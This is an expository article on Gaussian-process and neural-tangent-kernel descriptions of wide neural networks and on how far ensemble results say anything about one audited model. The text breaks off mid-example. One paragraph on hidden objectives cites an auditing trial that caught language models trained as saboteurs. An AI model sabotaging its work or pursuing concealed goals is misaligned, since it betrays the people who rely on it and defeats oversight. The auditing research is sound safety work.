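# What a Gaussian-process description of neural networks can and cannot say about one trained model

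## Gaussian processes, random networks and the auditor's question

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It extends the ordinary bell curve, which describes one uncertain number, to describe an uncertain number for every possible input and how these numbers vary together. Statisticians use Gaussian processes to fit curves to data and to estimate how far to trust the fit. A very wide neural network with random weights computes a function that behaves approximately like a random draw from a Gaussian process, and related theorems cover networks after training.

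These are statements about a population of networks. An auditor is someone who must judge a single model from that population by its weights, training record and behaviour. Whether a fact about the population helps depends on what the auditor wants to know.

### Networks and their random weights

Take a bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Each application is a list of numbers, x: income, existing debt, years at the present address and so on. A feed-forward network turns this list into a score in stages, or layers, with no loops back. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ, for example the function that replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. In symbols, the sum at neuron i of one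 layer depends on the sums z_j of the layer before it:

z_i = b_i + Σ_j W_ij σ(z_j)

Here W_ij is the weight on the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and b_i is the bias. The first layer takes the raw inputs in place of σ(z_j). The last layer outputs the score f(x), and the bank approves the loan if the score exceeds some threshold. The layers in between are the hidden layers, and the width of a hidden layer is the number of neurons in it. A small network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of width 100 and one output has 12,301 adjustable numbers. From here on, "weights" means all of these numbers, including the biases.

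A training program sets these numbers. It starts from some initial values and changes them in small steps that reduce the errors on past applications whose outcome the bank knows. If the initial values were all equal, the neurons in a layer would perform the same computation, receive the same corrections, and continue to act as one neuron. So the program draws each weight at random, usually from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance C/n, where n is the number of neurons that feed into the layer and C is a constant. Dividing by n keeps the variance of each neuron's sum from growing with the width, because the sum has n independent terms, each with a variance of order 1/n.

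If a network's weights are random, so is the function it computes. The *ensemble* is the population of networks obtained by repeatedly drawing the initial weights, whether or not the networks are then trained. A *draw* is one network from the ensemble, with specific weights, such as a model that a bank puts into service.

In *Architectural Bias on Representations*, a lecture for an MIT course, Bernstein visualizes an ensemble by drawing 1,000 random networks and plotting each network as one point, its output on one input against its output on another. For three-layer networks of width 1,000, the cloud of points looks like a two-dimensional Gaussian whose shape depends on how similar the two inputs are.

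### Gaussian processes and their predictions

A family of random variables is a Gaussian process if, whichever finitely many of them one picks, those variables together follow a multidimensional Gaussian distribution. This standard definition comes from *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), and tutorials such as Broderick (2026) still use it. Here, each possible input x has one random variable, f(x), which is the value of the random function at x. For example, the scores of any five loan applications follow a five-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

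Two ingredients fix the whole process. One is the mean function, m(x), the average of f(x) over all the random functions, which users commonly set to zero. The other is the *kernel*, k(x, x′), which gives the covariance of f(x) and f(x′). A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2)

which equals 1 when the two inputs coincide, about 0.61 when they lie one unit apart and about 0.01 at three units. The kernel therefore encodes what counts as similar. Two applicants with a kernel value close to 1 get nearly the same score in almost every function that the process generates, while the scores of two applicants with a value near zero have almost nothing to do with each other.

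So far no data have come in. Suppose now that the bank has n past applications, X, with their observed outcomes y, and treats each outcome as the true function value plus random noise of variance s². One can picture the next step as generating functions from the process and throwing away those that disagree with the data. For Gaussians no such labour is necessary, since a formula gives the result directly. The average of the functions that remain, each weighted by how well it fits, is the *posterior mean*:

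mean(x) = k(x, X) [K(X, X) + s²I]⁻¹ y

The row k(x, X) holds the n kernel values between the new application x and each past one. The n-by-n table K(X, X) holds the kernel values among the past applications. I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), so s²I adds the noise variance to each diagonal entry. The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse, and y is the column of observed outcomes. The row k(x, X) gives more influence to past applicants who resemble the new one, and the inverse corrects for redundancy, so that ten near-copies of one past applicant do not count as ten independent observations.

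A second formula gives the variance that remains:

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K(X, X) + s²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the amount the data remove. With a single past case, an outcome of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the squared exponential kernel gives a prediction of 0.55 one unit away and reduces the variance from 1 to 0.67. Three units away, the prediction is 0.01 and the variance is still almost 1. The second formula does not contain the outcomes y, so for a given kernel and noise level, the remaining uncertainty depends only on where the past inputs lie, and surprising outcomes do not raise it.

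The result is another Gaussian process, with a new mean and a new kernel. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018), a review of the connections between the two fields, stresses that simple linear algebra is enough to find the new mean and kernel. The formulas assume a continuous outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, one can code repayment as 1 and default as −1 and treat them as ordinary numbers, or use approximate methods made for classification.

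### Three kinds of claim

Statements about "the model" in the loan case may be about the ensemble, the input-output function of one network, or the mechanism inside that network.

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained 500 networks on a Taiwanese dataset of real credit defaults, varying only the random seed that set the initial weights. (The "ensembles" of the title are committees of networks that vote, which is a different use of the word from the one here.) On average the networks classified 82.0 percent of the test cases correctly, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point, but 24 of them picked at random were not unanimous on 8.2 percent of the test cases. On a much smaller German credit dataset the figure was 57 percent, and it was still 26 percent when the networks differed only in the omission of one record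 from the training data. These figures describe the ensemble and don't give a particular network's decision on a particular applicant.

Claims about one network's *function* are about which output it gives for which input. Two examples are "this network gives Ms A a score of 0.3, and would give her 0.6 if her debt were 2,000 lower" and "this network never lowers a score when income rises and all else stays the same." Someone who can query the network but not inspect its internals can check the first claim by running the network twice. The second claim covers every possible application, and no finite number of queries can prove it without further argument.

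Here the function means the score, not just the decision. Black and colleagues prove that for any two-way classifier one can construct another that makes the same decision on every input but whose score responds almost arbitrarily to small changes in the input, except close to the boundary between yes and no. They also measured this response in their trained networks, using the gradient of the score with respect to each input column, a common way to rank columns by importance. For the same German applicant, two networks with different seeds shared on average little more than one of their top five columns. For the Taiwanese data the overlap was nearly four out of five, but there even two different applicants scored by the same network shared almost three. Black and colleagues take the differences as a sign that the networks reach their predictions by different processes. Networks with different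 gradients do compute different functions, so they cannot be carrying out identical computations. The converse does not hold, because the gradient with respect to the input depends only on the function, and networks with equal gradients could still differ in their internal computations.

A *mechanism* is the sequence of internal computations by which one model turns an input into an output. For example, someone might claim that the first hidden layer of the bank's network computes the ratio of debt to income, the second compares this ratio with a limit that depends on age, and the output layer subtracts a penalty if the ratio is over the limit. To check this claim, an auditor has to record the network's activations (the outputs of its neurons) and alter some of them to see what happens to the score.

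The ratio of debt to income in this example is a *feature*, meaning a property of the input that the model represents internally. Often no single neuron represents such a property. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the inner workings of networks, that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions in a layer's activations, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. "Feature" also has two other meanings. Black and colleagues use it for each input column, and in the literature on kernels it means one of the functions of the input, such as x, x² and x³, that a linear model takes as inputs.

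The same review gives an example of how different a network's mechanism can be from what its function suggests. A small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A schoolchild could write down this function, but the network computed it using a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves, which researchers understood only afterwards.

### The auditor's three questions

The auditor of the bank's model wants to know which features the model uses, why it made a given decision, and whether it pursues a hidden objective.

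If "feature" means an input column, the auditor can answer the question about features with a claim about the function, by changing the postcode, keeping the other columns fixed, and checking whether the score changes. The question is harder if the bank has removed the postcode from the data, because the network may compute a stand-in for it from other columns. Whether it does is a question about what the network represents, so answering it requires a claim about the mechanism.

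The question "Why did it refuse Ms A?" can also be read in two ways. She may want to know what she would have to change to get the loan, which the function alone is enough to answer. A court or regulator may want to know what the refusal was based on, which requires describing the part of the mechanism that operated in her case. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish both from the broader question of how a model solves a whole class of problems, which is the main subject of research on mechanisms.

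A hidden objective is a goal or rule that steers a model's behaviour but does not show in ordinary use or testing. In the loan case, it could be a rule that approves any application containing an odd combination of entries. The network's function determines whether it behaves this way, on inputs that a test set will almost certainly miss, but deciding whether something inside it counts as an objective requires understanding its mechanism. Whether a model has a hidden objective has become a practical question for large language models. In a trial described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an auditor at the AI company Anthropic correctly identified three of five models as saboteurs and the other two as harmless, although nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal themselves. Showing that an audit has missed nothing is harder,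 and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists it as one of the two major challenges for such audits.

All three questions are about one network, and their answers are claims about its function or mechanism. A claim about the ensemble can still be evidence, as long as something connects the ensemble to that network.

### What made the description attractive

Rasmussen and Williams remark in their chapter *Regression* that networks with several layers are much harder to treat mathematically than models built on fixed functions of the input, except in the limit of infinitely many hidden neurons. In that limit the distribution of the network's outputs becomes a Gaussian process, whose kernel depends on the architecture and on the nonlinear function σ. This considerably helped people who wanted to understand networks, because they could compute and study an explicit kernel instead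 of thousands of individually meaningless weights.

The predictions are exact, too, in the sense that they follow from a formula and do not hang on the course of a training run. One can rewrite the posterior mean as a sum over the past cases,

mean(x) = Σ_i a_i k(x_i, x)

where the coefficients a_i are the entries of [K(X, X) + s²I]⁻¹ y. For the loan this is a ledger: so much of the score comes from the first past applicant, so much from the second, and the entries add up exactly to the prediction. Few statements about an ordinary network are as tidy. The price is computation, since the work grows with the cube of the number of training cases. To predict the forces in the joints of a robot arm from 44,484 examples, Rasmussen and Williams had to fall back on an approximation built on 4,096 of them. Its squared error was about a seventh of that of linear regression.

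Finally, a Gaussian process gives each prediction a variance that grows with distance from the data, which an ordinary network's score lacks. This variance depends, however, on the choice of kernel. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a process whose functions vary over a distance of about one unit, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, then fitted the data with kernels of the wrong scale. With a scale of 0.3, the fit estimated the noise at 0.00005 and treated every wiggle as signal, and the error bars widened quickly between data points. With a scale of 3, it estimated the noise at 0.89 and attributed most of the variation to it.

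## What the equivalence theorems state

Radford Neal derived the Gaussian-process limit for networks with one hidden layer in a thesis published in 1996. Later authors extended his result to deep networks, Bayesian inference and training by gradient descent.

### One hidden layer

Suppose the bank's network has a single hidden layer of width n. Its score is

f(x) = b + Σ_j W_j σ(h_j(x))

where h_j(x) is the weighted sum at hidden neuron j. All weights are independent random numbers. The output weights W_j have mean zero and variance C/n, and the bias b is Gaussian with variance B. Now fix two applications, x and x′, before drawing any weights. Neuron j contributes W_jσ(h_j(x)) to the first score and W_jσ(h_j(x′)) to the second. Different neurons have separate weights from the same distributions, so the n pairs of contributions are independent and identically distributed, and the factor 1/n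 in the variance keeps each of them small. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent contributions approaches a Gaussian distribution, whatever the distribution of a single contribution. The two scores therefore approach a two-dimensional Gaussian as n grows. With five applications the same argument gives a five-dimensional Gaussian, and so on for any finite number, which is the definition of a Gaussian process.

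The mean is zero. The covariance is

K(x, x′) = B + C · E[σ(h(x)) σ(h(x′))]

where E stands for the average over the random weights of one hidden neuron. Each neuron contributes C/n times this average, and there are n neurons.

The output weights need not be Gaussian for the limit to be Gaussian, but the bias must be. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, points out that a non-Gaussian bias keeps the output non-Gaussian at any width, because the bias is a single term that does not average out as width grows. He also corrects a slip in Neal's thesis, which took two outputs of the same network to be independent because different weights lead into them. At finite width the outputs are dependent because they share the same hidden neurons, and this dependence disappears only in the infinite-width limit.

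### Deeper networks

Deep networks are harder to analyze because the sums in the second hidden layer all depend on the same first-layer activations. The central limit theorem for independent terms therefore does not apply directly to the third layer.

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, avoid the difficulty by letting the widths go to infinity one after another, starting with the layer nearest the input. When they come to a given layer, the sums feeding it already form independent Gaussian processes, and Neal's argument applies again. The result is a recursion for the kernel:

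K₁(x, x′) = B + C (x · x′)/d

K_{l+1}(x, x′) = B + C · E[σ(u) σ(v)]

Here d is the number of input columns and x · x′ is the inner product of the two inputs. The pair (u, v) is Gaussian with mean zero, variances K_l(x, x) and K_l(x′, x′), and covariance K_l(x, x′). The next layer's kernel for x and x′ depends only on these two variances and the covariance.

Widening all hidden layers together is closer to how networks are built than making each layer infinite in turn. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Matthews, Rowland and colleagues prove that the same limit holds in this case, even when the layers grow at very different rates, provided that the weights are Gaussian and |σ(u)| is at most c + m|u| for some constants c and m. Hanin extends the result to other weight distributions with mean zero and finite moments, and to almost any σ used in practice.

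Hanin's proof also gives the clearest picture of why the limit exists. Suppose the weights are Gaussian and someone has drawn all of them except those of the output layer. Given the last hidden layer, the scores are then exactly Gaussian, with covariance

B + (C/n) Σ_j σ(z_j(x)) σ(z_j(x′))

This covariance is random because it depends on the weights already drawn. But it is an average over n neurons, and Hanin shows that the neurons depend on each other weakly enough for a law of large numbers to hold. As the width grows, the average converges to the value in the recursion, so the limit is a single Gaussian process.

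The equivalence theorems assume independent weights, and the limit can change without that assumption. Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, study networks in which all weights leaving a neuron share a random scale. If some of these scales are large enough to dominate the sum over neurons, the covariance stays random however wide the network is, and the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels.

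Suppose σ is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and let B = 0 and C = 2. ReLU zeroes the negative half of a mean-zero Gaussian's values, which halves their mean square, so C = 2 keeps the variance the same from layer to layer. Suppose also that two inputs have length one and are at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that the first-layer weights are scaled so that each first-layer sum has variance 1.

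The first-layer sums for the two inputs are uncorrelated, so u and v are independent standard Gaussians. The mean of σ(u) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Hence E[σ(u)σ(v)] = 1/(2π), and after one hidden layer the correlation is 2/(2π) = 1/π, about 0.318. It is positive because ReLU never returns a negative number. From there on, a closed formula that Cho and Saul found in 2009 takes the correlation c of one layer to that of the next:

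c → [√(1 − c²) + c (π − arccos c)] / π

The correlation is 0.494 with two hidden layers and 0.605 with three. As the number of layers grows, it slowly approaches 1, and the random network gives nearly the same output for every input of the same length.

This calculation used the inputs, the depth, σ and the two variances, but no labels. The bank would get the same kernel if it shuffled the repayment records or had none yet. The kernel also does not depend on what the columns mean. It depends on the inputs only through their lengths and inner products, so swapping the income and postcode columns in every application leaves it unchanged.

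### The order of the steps

The theorems concern *convergence in distribution*. As the width grows, the ensemble average of any bounded, continuous function of the outputs approaches its average over the Gaussian process. For a fixed set of inputs, the probability that the outputs fall in a given region also converges, provided the Gaussian limit puts zero probability on the region's boundary.

Suppose the bank approves scores above zero, and the two inputs of the example are the applications of Ms A and Mr B. With one hidden layer, their limiting correlation of 0.318 means that about 30 percent of wide random networks approve both, against 25 percent if the scores were independent. With three hidden layers, about 35 percent approve both. The limit does not determine which networks these are, because that depends on the random draws. As the width grows, the distribution of scores across random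 networks converges, but a particular network of width 100 does not turn into a particular network of width 1,000.

The equivalence theorems start with a finite set of inputs and a tolerance. For that choice, there is a width beyond which the outputs are Gaussian to within the tolerance. The weights are drawn only after the inputs, tolerance and width are set. A different set of inputs may need a greater width. The theorems don't cover an input that an auditor finds by searching the weights of a finished model, because that input depends on the draw. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a 2026 paper on algorithms that take one network's weights as given, draws the same contrast with other work on wide random networks, which almost always holds the inputs fixed and varies the weights.

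Stronger versions of the theorems cover infinitely many inputs. Matthews and colleagues cover countably many, but warn that this leaves out continuity, boundedness and differentiability, which depend on uncountably many inputs at once. Hanin's theorem covers every input in a closed and bounded region and treats the network's function there as a single random object. It includes continuity and boundedness, but not differentiability. It therefore also applies to the highest score that a network gives to any application in the region, even though finding that application would require a search through the weights. The theorem still describes only how this highest score varies over the population of networks.

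### The error at finite width

A limit theorem alone does not give the error for a network of width 100, but the error is easy to calculate in the ReLU example with one hidden layer and one input. Given the hidden layer, the score is Gaussian with variance (2/n) Σ_j σ(h_j)². Across draws of the hidden layer, this variance has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(5/n), or 0.22 at width 100. The population of scores is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with slightly different variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. Kurtosis, a standard measure of tail weight, is 3 for a Gaussian and 3 + 15/n for this mixture, which is 3.15 at width 100 and 3.015 at width 1,000.

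The same dependence on width holds much more generally. Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for one fixed input and any fixed depth, the error is at most a constant divided by the width. They measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. They also prove a matching lower bound, so the rate cannot be improved.

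For several fixed inputs, they proved a rate of only one over the square root of the width, in a weaker distance, and conjectured that the true rate was again one over the width. Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, obtained the conjectured rate in total variation distance. Their result requires the limiting covariance matrix for the chosen inputs to be invertible, which fails if, in the limit, one of the scores is an exact combination of the others.

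The constant in these bounds depends on the inputs, and often nobody has worked out how. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, work out this dependence for an earlier bound by Basteri and Trevisan. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square gap between random networks and functions drawn from the Gaussian process when the two are paired to make that gap as small as possible. For one hidden layer and a polynomial σ, the total gap over N inputs is at most of order √(N/n). For the 44,484 robot-arm examples of the previous section, the width n would have to be well above 44,484 for this bound to be small. Much of this growth comes from adding up the squared gaps at all N inputs, and the bound on the average gap per input does not grow with N.

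Wiederhold and colleagues then extend the result to the whole function. For one hidden layer, a polynomial σ and any closed and bounded set of inputs, the largest gap anywhere in the set shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. Networks in use rarely have a polynomial σ, and the known rates for other functions are much slower. Favaro and colleagues prove a rate of one over the eighth root of the width, at any depth, so halving the guaranteed error takes 256 times the width. An earlier bound for inputs on a sphere, which also covers ReLU, has an exponent just below 1/(8d − 2) for one hidden layer. For the bank's 20 columns the exponent is about 1/158, and halving the guaranteed error would take a network more than 10⁴⁷ times as wide. The true error may be far smaller, but this kind of guarantee has no practical use.

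Other recent work does not assume Gaussian weights. The 2025 paper *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* gives the first bound of its type for general weight distributions and a σ with bounded slope. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) and *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) address the same question.

Experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. Matthews and colleagues passed ten random inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks and compared the outputs with 2,000 samples from the limiting process, repeating each comparison 20 times. The discrepancy fell as width increased, but was larger for deeper networks of the same width.

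Even the best rate allows an error of order 1/n in a probability. At width 1,000, that error is small compared with a probability of 30 percent, but too large to distinguish an event that happens in one network in a million from one that never happens.

### Conditioning on data

So far the networks are untrained. One Bayesian way to use the bank's records is to treat the ensemble as a prior distribution and weight each network by its *likelihood*, the probability (or probability density) of the observed outcomes if that network's function were the true one. The reweighted ensemble is the posterior. For the limiting Gaussian process with Gaussian noise, the two formulas of the previous section give the posterior exactly, with K as the kernel. Whether the posterior of finite networks approaches this limiting posterior is a separate question.

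In *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020), Hron, Bahri and colleagues prove that it does, and once the prior converges the reason is short. For any quantity q, the posterior average is

E[q · likelihood] / E[likelihood]

where both averages run over the prior ensemble. If q and the likelihood are bounded and continuous, convergence in distribution applies to the numerator and to the denominator, so the ratio converges too. The likelihood may depend on the weights only through the outputs on the training inputs, its form must not change with the width, and its average in the limit must be positive. Gaussian noise on a continuous outcome satisfies these conditions, and so do the usual probabilities for classification. In the second case the limiting posterior exists but is no longer Gaussian. Means and variances need an extra condition, because they are averages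 of unbounded quantities.

To check the theorem, Hron and colleagues needed samples from the exact posterior of a finite network, which is usually out of reach. On a small dataset with one input column they could use rejection sampling. They drew random weights for a network with three hidden layers, computed its outputs on the training inputs, and kept the network with a probability that fell exponentially with its squared error. They made 2 million attempts at each width:

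| Width of each hidden layer | Networks kept | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,187 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 6,796 | 0.34% |
| 100 | 8,348 | 0.42% |
| 1,000 | 8,596 | 0.43% |

As the width rose, the mean and covariance of the surviving networks' outputs at 100 test points approached those of the Gaussian process. The share of networks that survived estimates the denominator in the ratio above, and it levels off as the theorem requires.

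This convergence concerns functions. Hron and colleagues tried several ways of defining a corresponding limit for the weights, and each led to pathologies. In one, the limiting posterior of every parameter except the output bias equals its prior, even though the posterior over functions differs from its prior. They add that little can be learned about finite networks from this result.

Matthews and colleagues had earlier compared the two posteriors on six small datasets, using a slower sampling method and networks with three hidden layers of only 50 neurons each. The results agreed closely on five datasets. They differed on the sixth, which covered the drag of yacht hulls and had the most input columns, and there the finite network predicted better. Celli and Peccati now show that, for finitely many inputs, the distance between the posteriors is again of order one over the width.

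Hardly anyone trains a network by drawing 2 million and keeping a few thousand. Lee and colleagues compared their Gaussian process with networks trained in the ordinary way to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that the networks' accuracy approached that of the process as the width grew. Similar accuracy does not imply the same distribution over functions, so one has to follow the training itself to establish whether the distributions match.

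### Training by gradient descent

Let the loss be half the sum of squared errors on the training inputs X with outcomes y, and let the steps be so small that training is a continuous motion. Each weight moves against the gradient of the loss. By the chain rule, the score on any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = − Σ_i T(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i)

where T(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to all the weights. This is the *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It measures how far a training step that raises the score on one input also raises the score on another. If T(x, x_i) is zero, correcting an error on case i leaves the score on x unchanged.

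For a finite network T depends on the random initial weights and changes as they move. Jacot and colleagues showed that both effects vanish in the limit, given the usual initialisation and a suitable scaling of the training steps. At initialisation T is then an average over so many neurons that it no longer varies between draws. During training it stays put, because with so many weights available, each has to move only slightly to fit the data. A network that moves so little is well described by its first-order approximation around the initial weights, a model linear in the weights. (Under other scalings the kernel does move, and so do the hidden representations.)

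With a constant T the equation is linear, and one can solve it. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, give the solution at every training time. The errors on the training inputs decay exponentially, and if T(X, X) is invertible, the trained function at the end is

f(x) = f₀(x) + T(x, X) T(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

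Here f₀ is the function at initialisation. Training adds a correction to f₀(x), which is a weighted sum of the initial errors y − f₀(X), with weights determined by the kernel. At each training input, the corrected function exactly equals the observed outcome.

The trained ensemble is again Gaussian. For fixed inputs, the only random quantities on the right are f₀(x) and f₀(X), which are jointly Gaussian with kernel K, and the formula is linear in them. Write A(x) for the row T(x, X) T(X, X)⁻¹ and A(x)ᵀ for the same numbers as a column. The mean and variance of the trained score are

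mean(x) = A(x) y

variance(x) = K(x, x) − 2 A(x) K(X, x) + A(x) K(X, X) A(x)ᵀ

The kernel K describes how the initial functions vary, and the kernel T describes how correcting the output at one input during training changes the outputs at other inputs. Neither kernel depends on the labels, which affect the mean but not the variance.

For this reason the trained ensemble generally differs from the Bayesian posterior, even when the posterior assumes no noise. The posterior has the same form, with K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ in place of A(x). An example is the earlier ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, with both layers trained on a single input whose outcome is 1. The test input has the same length as the training input and is at right angles to it. For this pair, K is 1/π of its value for identical inputs, and T is 1/(2π) of its own. The Bayesian prediction for the test input is therefore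 0.318, while the average prediction of the trained networks is 0.159. The variance falls from 1 to 0.899 in the posterior and to 0.924 in the trained ensemble. The trained variance is never smaller than the posterior variance, because setting A(x) to K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ minimises the variance. Hron and colleagues also found in their experiment that the posterior of the wide networks was clearly distinct from the NTK prediction.

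The two coincide if T is proportional to K. This happens in the one-layer network of Mosig García and colleagues if training changes only the output weights, because the gradients with respect to those weights contribute exactly K. Training a wide network in this way amounts to drawing one function from the noise-free posterior. If the Bayesian model includes noise, its posterior stays uncertain even at the training inputs, whereas all the trained networks pass through the data.

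There are fewer finite-width bounds for trained networks than for random ones. For one hidden layer and a fixed test input, Mosig García and colleagues bound the squared Wasserstein distance from the output's distribution to the limiting Gaussian by a constant times (log n)/n. The bound holds throughout training, up to times that grow as a power of the width. They assume that the width is large enough relative to the training data, and that σ and its slope are bounded and change at a limited rate, which is true of the hyperbolic tangent but not of ReLU.

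The table sets the theorems side by side. In each, the inputs come first.

| Theorem | What is random | What is fixed | What converges | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer (Neal) | Initial weights | A finite set of inputs | Joint distribution of the outputs, to a Gaussian | Independent weights, variance C/n, Gaussian output bias |
| Deep networks (Matthews and colleagues) | Initial weights | Depth and a countable set of inputs | Joint distribution of the outputs, to a Gaussian process | Gaussian weights; σ continuous and below a straight line; all widths grow |
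| Deep networks (Hanin) | Initial weights | Depth and a closed, bounded region of inputs | Distribution of the whole function on the region | Independent weights with finite moments; Gaussian biases |
| Error at finite width (Celli and Peccati) | Initial weights | Depth and a finite set of inputs | Distance to the Gaussian limit, to zero as 1/n | Gaussian weights; invertible limiting covariance |
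| Bayesian posterior (Hron and colleagues) | Weights, reweighted by the likelihood | Training data, test inputs and form of the likelihood | Posterior over functions, to the posterior of the limit | Convergent prior; bounded, continuous likelihood |
| Gradient training (Jacot and colleagues; Mosig García and colleagues for the rate) | Initial weights only | Training data and test inputs | Distribution of the trained outputs, to a Gaussian with the mean and variance above | Squared loss, very small steps, NTK scaling, invertible T(X, X) |

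## Which statements about the ensemble hold for each member

The theorems in the previous section describe how outputs vary across networks when the inputs are fixed. An auditor instead has one fixed network and many possible inputs. Some facts about the ensemble hold for nearly every wide network in it, but others do not determine how an individual network behaves.

### Two averages

Let f(x; θ) be the score that a network with weights θ gives to application x. Averaging over networks with x fixed gives one number per application, while averaging over inputs with θ fixed gives one number per network. Physicists call the first average annealed and the second quenched, because the second keeps the weights frozen. The two are easy to confuse because both average the same function over something random.

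The random ReLU network with one hidden layer shows how far apart they can be. Let it have no biases and output weights of variance 2/n, let the d columns of an application be independent standard Gaussians, and let the first-layer weights have variance 1/d. The average over networks is zero for every application, because each output weight is as likely to be negative as positive. For the average over inputs, let w_j be the list of weights into hidden neuron j. The neuron's average activation is its length |w_j| divided by √(2π), so the network's average score is

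Σ_j W_j |w_j| / √(2π)

At every width, this number has mean zero and variance 1/π across draws. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.56, compared with 1 for the score of one typical applicant. So one wide network scores applicants favourably overall and another unfavourably, although the ensemble average is zero for every applicant. An auditor who assumed that this zero also held for the bank's model would usually be wrong.

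*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, presents algorithms that estimate a single network's average output over Gaussian inputs. The researchers draw the weights at random, compare each estimate with the true value for the same network, and only then average over draws to find the typical size of the error.

Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) also keep the weights fixed in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*. They follow the mean and covariance of the activations over the data from layer to layer, in both trained and untrained networks. In a comparison with earlier work on ensembles, they explain when an average over networks describes a single network.

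### Self-averaging

Helias and Dahmen (2019), in *Statistical field theory for neural networks*, call a quantity self-averaging if its variation between draws is small compared with a bound chosen in advance, such as the accuracy of a measurement. They study random networks with loops, but the definition carries over to feed-forward networks. Self-averaging is always a property of a particular quantity. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) notes that some averages over a weight matrix can be stable while other quantities computed from the same matrix keep varying, however large the matrix is.

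Take the overlap between the hidden activations for two inputs,

O(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ_k σ(z_k(x)) σ(z_k(x′))

where k runs over the n neurons of the layer. For the applications of Ms A and Mr B, which were at right angles, the overlap in the first hidden layer has mean 1/(2π), or 0.159. Its standard deviation is 0.47/√n, which is 0.047 at width 100, 0.015 at width 1,000 and 0.005 at width 10,000. Someone who knows only the architecture and the two inputs can therefore state the overlap in a very wide random network to within a few percent, without looking at the weights.

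Each neuron in the first hidden layer has its own independent weights, so an average over neurons in one network approximates an average over networks for one neuron. Neurons in deeper layers depend on each other only weakly. A network of width 10,000 contains 10,000 draws of a hidden neuron but only one draw of the output, so no averaging reduces the standard deviation of the output on Ms A's application, which is 1 at every width.

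Fischer and colleagues extend the point from the overlap to the whole distribution of activations across neurons. In a wide random network, about a quarter of the first-layer neurons are active for both Ms A and Mr B, a quarter for neither, and half for exactly one of them. At width 1,000, the fraction active for both varies between draws by only about 1.4 percentage points, but which neurons are in that fraction is random. Before the draw, all neurons in a layer have the same distribution, so a description of the ensemble cannot include a statement like "neuron 17 responds to Ms A". It also cannot specify the directions of the applicants' hidden representations, because the overlaps fix only their lengths and the angles between them, and rotating all the representations together would leave the overlaps unchanged.

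The overlap also connects the two averages. Each neuron in a wide random network has a mean activation over the data. Fischer and colleagues show that, for a large dataset, the average of the squares of these means over the neurons equals the average overlap over pairs of different inputs. The ensemble thus predicts the typical size of the neurons' mean activations in one network, but not which neurons have large means.

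### One prediction in two networks

The difference matters most for decisions. Suppose the bank has a single past record, with outcome 2, and wants a score for one new applicant. The kernel K is 1 for each application with itself and 0.6 between the two. There is no noise, and the bank trains only the last layer. The trained-ensemble formula then reduces to

f(new) = f₀(new) + 0.6 × (2 − f₀(old))

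where f₀ is the score before training. Both initial scores have mean zero, so the trained score has mean 1.2. Its variance is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, which gives a standard deviation of 0.8.

Now take two draws from this ensemble:

| | Initial score, old record | Initial score, new applicant | Correction from training | Final score, new applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 | 2.0 |
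| Network 2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 | 0.6 |

Both networks fit the old record exactly. If the bank approves scores above 1, it would approve the new applicant using network 1 and refuse using network 2. The Gaussian process gives the applicant's score a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so about 60 percent of draws exceed 1 and would lead to approval.

One can trace the disagreement to its source by rewriting the formula as

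f(new) = 1.2 + [f₀(new) − 0.6 f₀(old)]

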